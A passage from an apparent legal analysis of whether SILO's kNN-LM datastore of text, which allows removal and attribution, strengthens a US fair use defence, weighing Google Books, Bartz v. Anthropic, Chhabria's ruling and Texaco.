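A New York court is now handling that case together with others against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, calls the combined litigation the most important opportunity yet to resolve the dispute. The fair use question was still before the court in November 2026, when *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* (Esfandiari, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published excerpts from 20 filings supporting its position.

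The Copyright Office was more sceptical of retrieval than of training in general. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when a system summarizes or shortens the works it finds, such as news articles, instead of pointing users to them. Many users want these summaries so they don't have to open the article.

### Does a datastore strengthen a fair use defence?

Min and colleagues argue that SILO's datastore strengthens a fair use defence because an operator can remove a work on request and trace predictions to their sources. None of these rulings concerned a kNN-LM datastore, but several are relevant to that argument.

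The Google Books case offers the best support for treating a datastore of copyrighted text as fair use. In 2015 the Second Circuit found fair use even though Google kept complete digital copies of millions of books. Users could see only snippets, the search results identified each book, and Google protected the files against theft. Owners could also exclude a book from snippet view by filling in an online form. A datastore with similar limits would share many of these features, and removing a work from it would be at least as effective.

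Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals. Alsup also held in *Bartz* that this was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a printed one and Anthropic did not share the files outside the company. An operator that buys its books could cite this ruling to justify keeping a searchable library of them, but not to justify giving users text from it.

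A language model uses stored text differently from Google Books. Google's index showed where words appeared, and Chhabria observed that it would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish. He said that training, by contrast, depends on the authors' choice and order of words. SILO's datastore also depends on wording. Its benefit probably comes in large part from shared wording, as Shao and colleagues found for retrieval in context. This makes it harder to argue that the datastore uses only facts.

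SILO has no equivalent of Google's fixed limit on snippets, and its datastore can make copying more likely. An operator would have to add a filter that catches near-copies as well as exact copies to offer protection similar to that in Google Books.

The source of the books also matters. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was a separate use and not fair use. According to Williams, Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. The books in SILO's experiments came from Books3, one of the pirated collections Anthropic downloaded. SILO was a research project, but a company that built its datastore from the same files would be in a weak position under Alsup's ruling.

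Chhabria was more lenient, holding that using pirated sources does not automatically defeat fair use and that a court should judge the downloading in light of its ultimate purpose. This reasoning helps a datastore operator only if the final use is transformative, which is less certain for retrieval than for training.

Removing a work on request would limit further harm, but it would not make the earlier copying lawful. Alsup wrote that buying a book after pirating it would not absolve Anthropic, although it might affect the damages. Honouring a removal request could similarly reduce the damages an operator owes. US law protects some online services that remove infringing material after a notice, but the main such protection covers material that users store on the service, so an operator who chooses the books for a datastore would have trouble relying on it. Owners would also have to discover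 that their works were in the datastore before they could object.

Giving credit does not by itself make copying fair, and attribution could even weaken a fair use defence. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted it against Texaco that the company had a practical way to pay for the articles it photocopied. If SILO's records let an operator calculate what it owes each author, the operator will find it harder to argue that licensing is impractical. Both California judges refused to count lost licence fees for transformative training, so the effect would depend on whether a court saw retrieval in the same way.

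Being able to delete a work would matter most if SILO's operator lost in court. Chhabria noted that a developer whose fair use defence fails can often pay for a licence and continue. If the two sides can't agree on a price, SILO's operator can delete the disputed book instead of training a new model.
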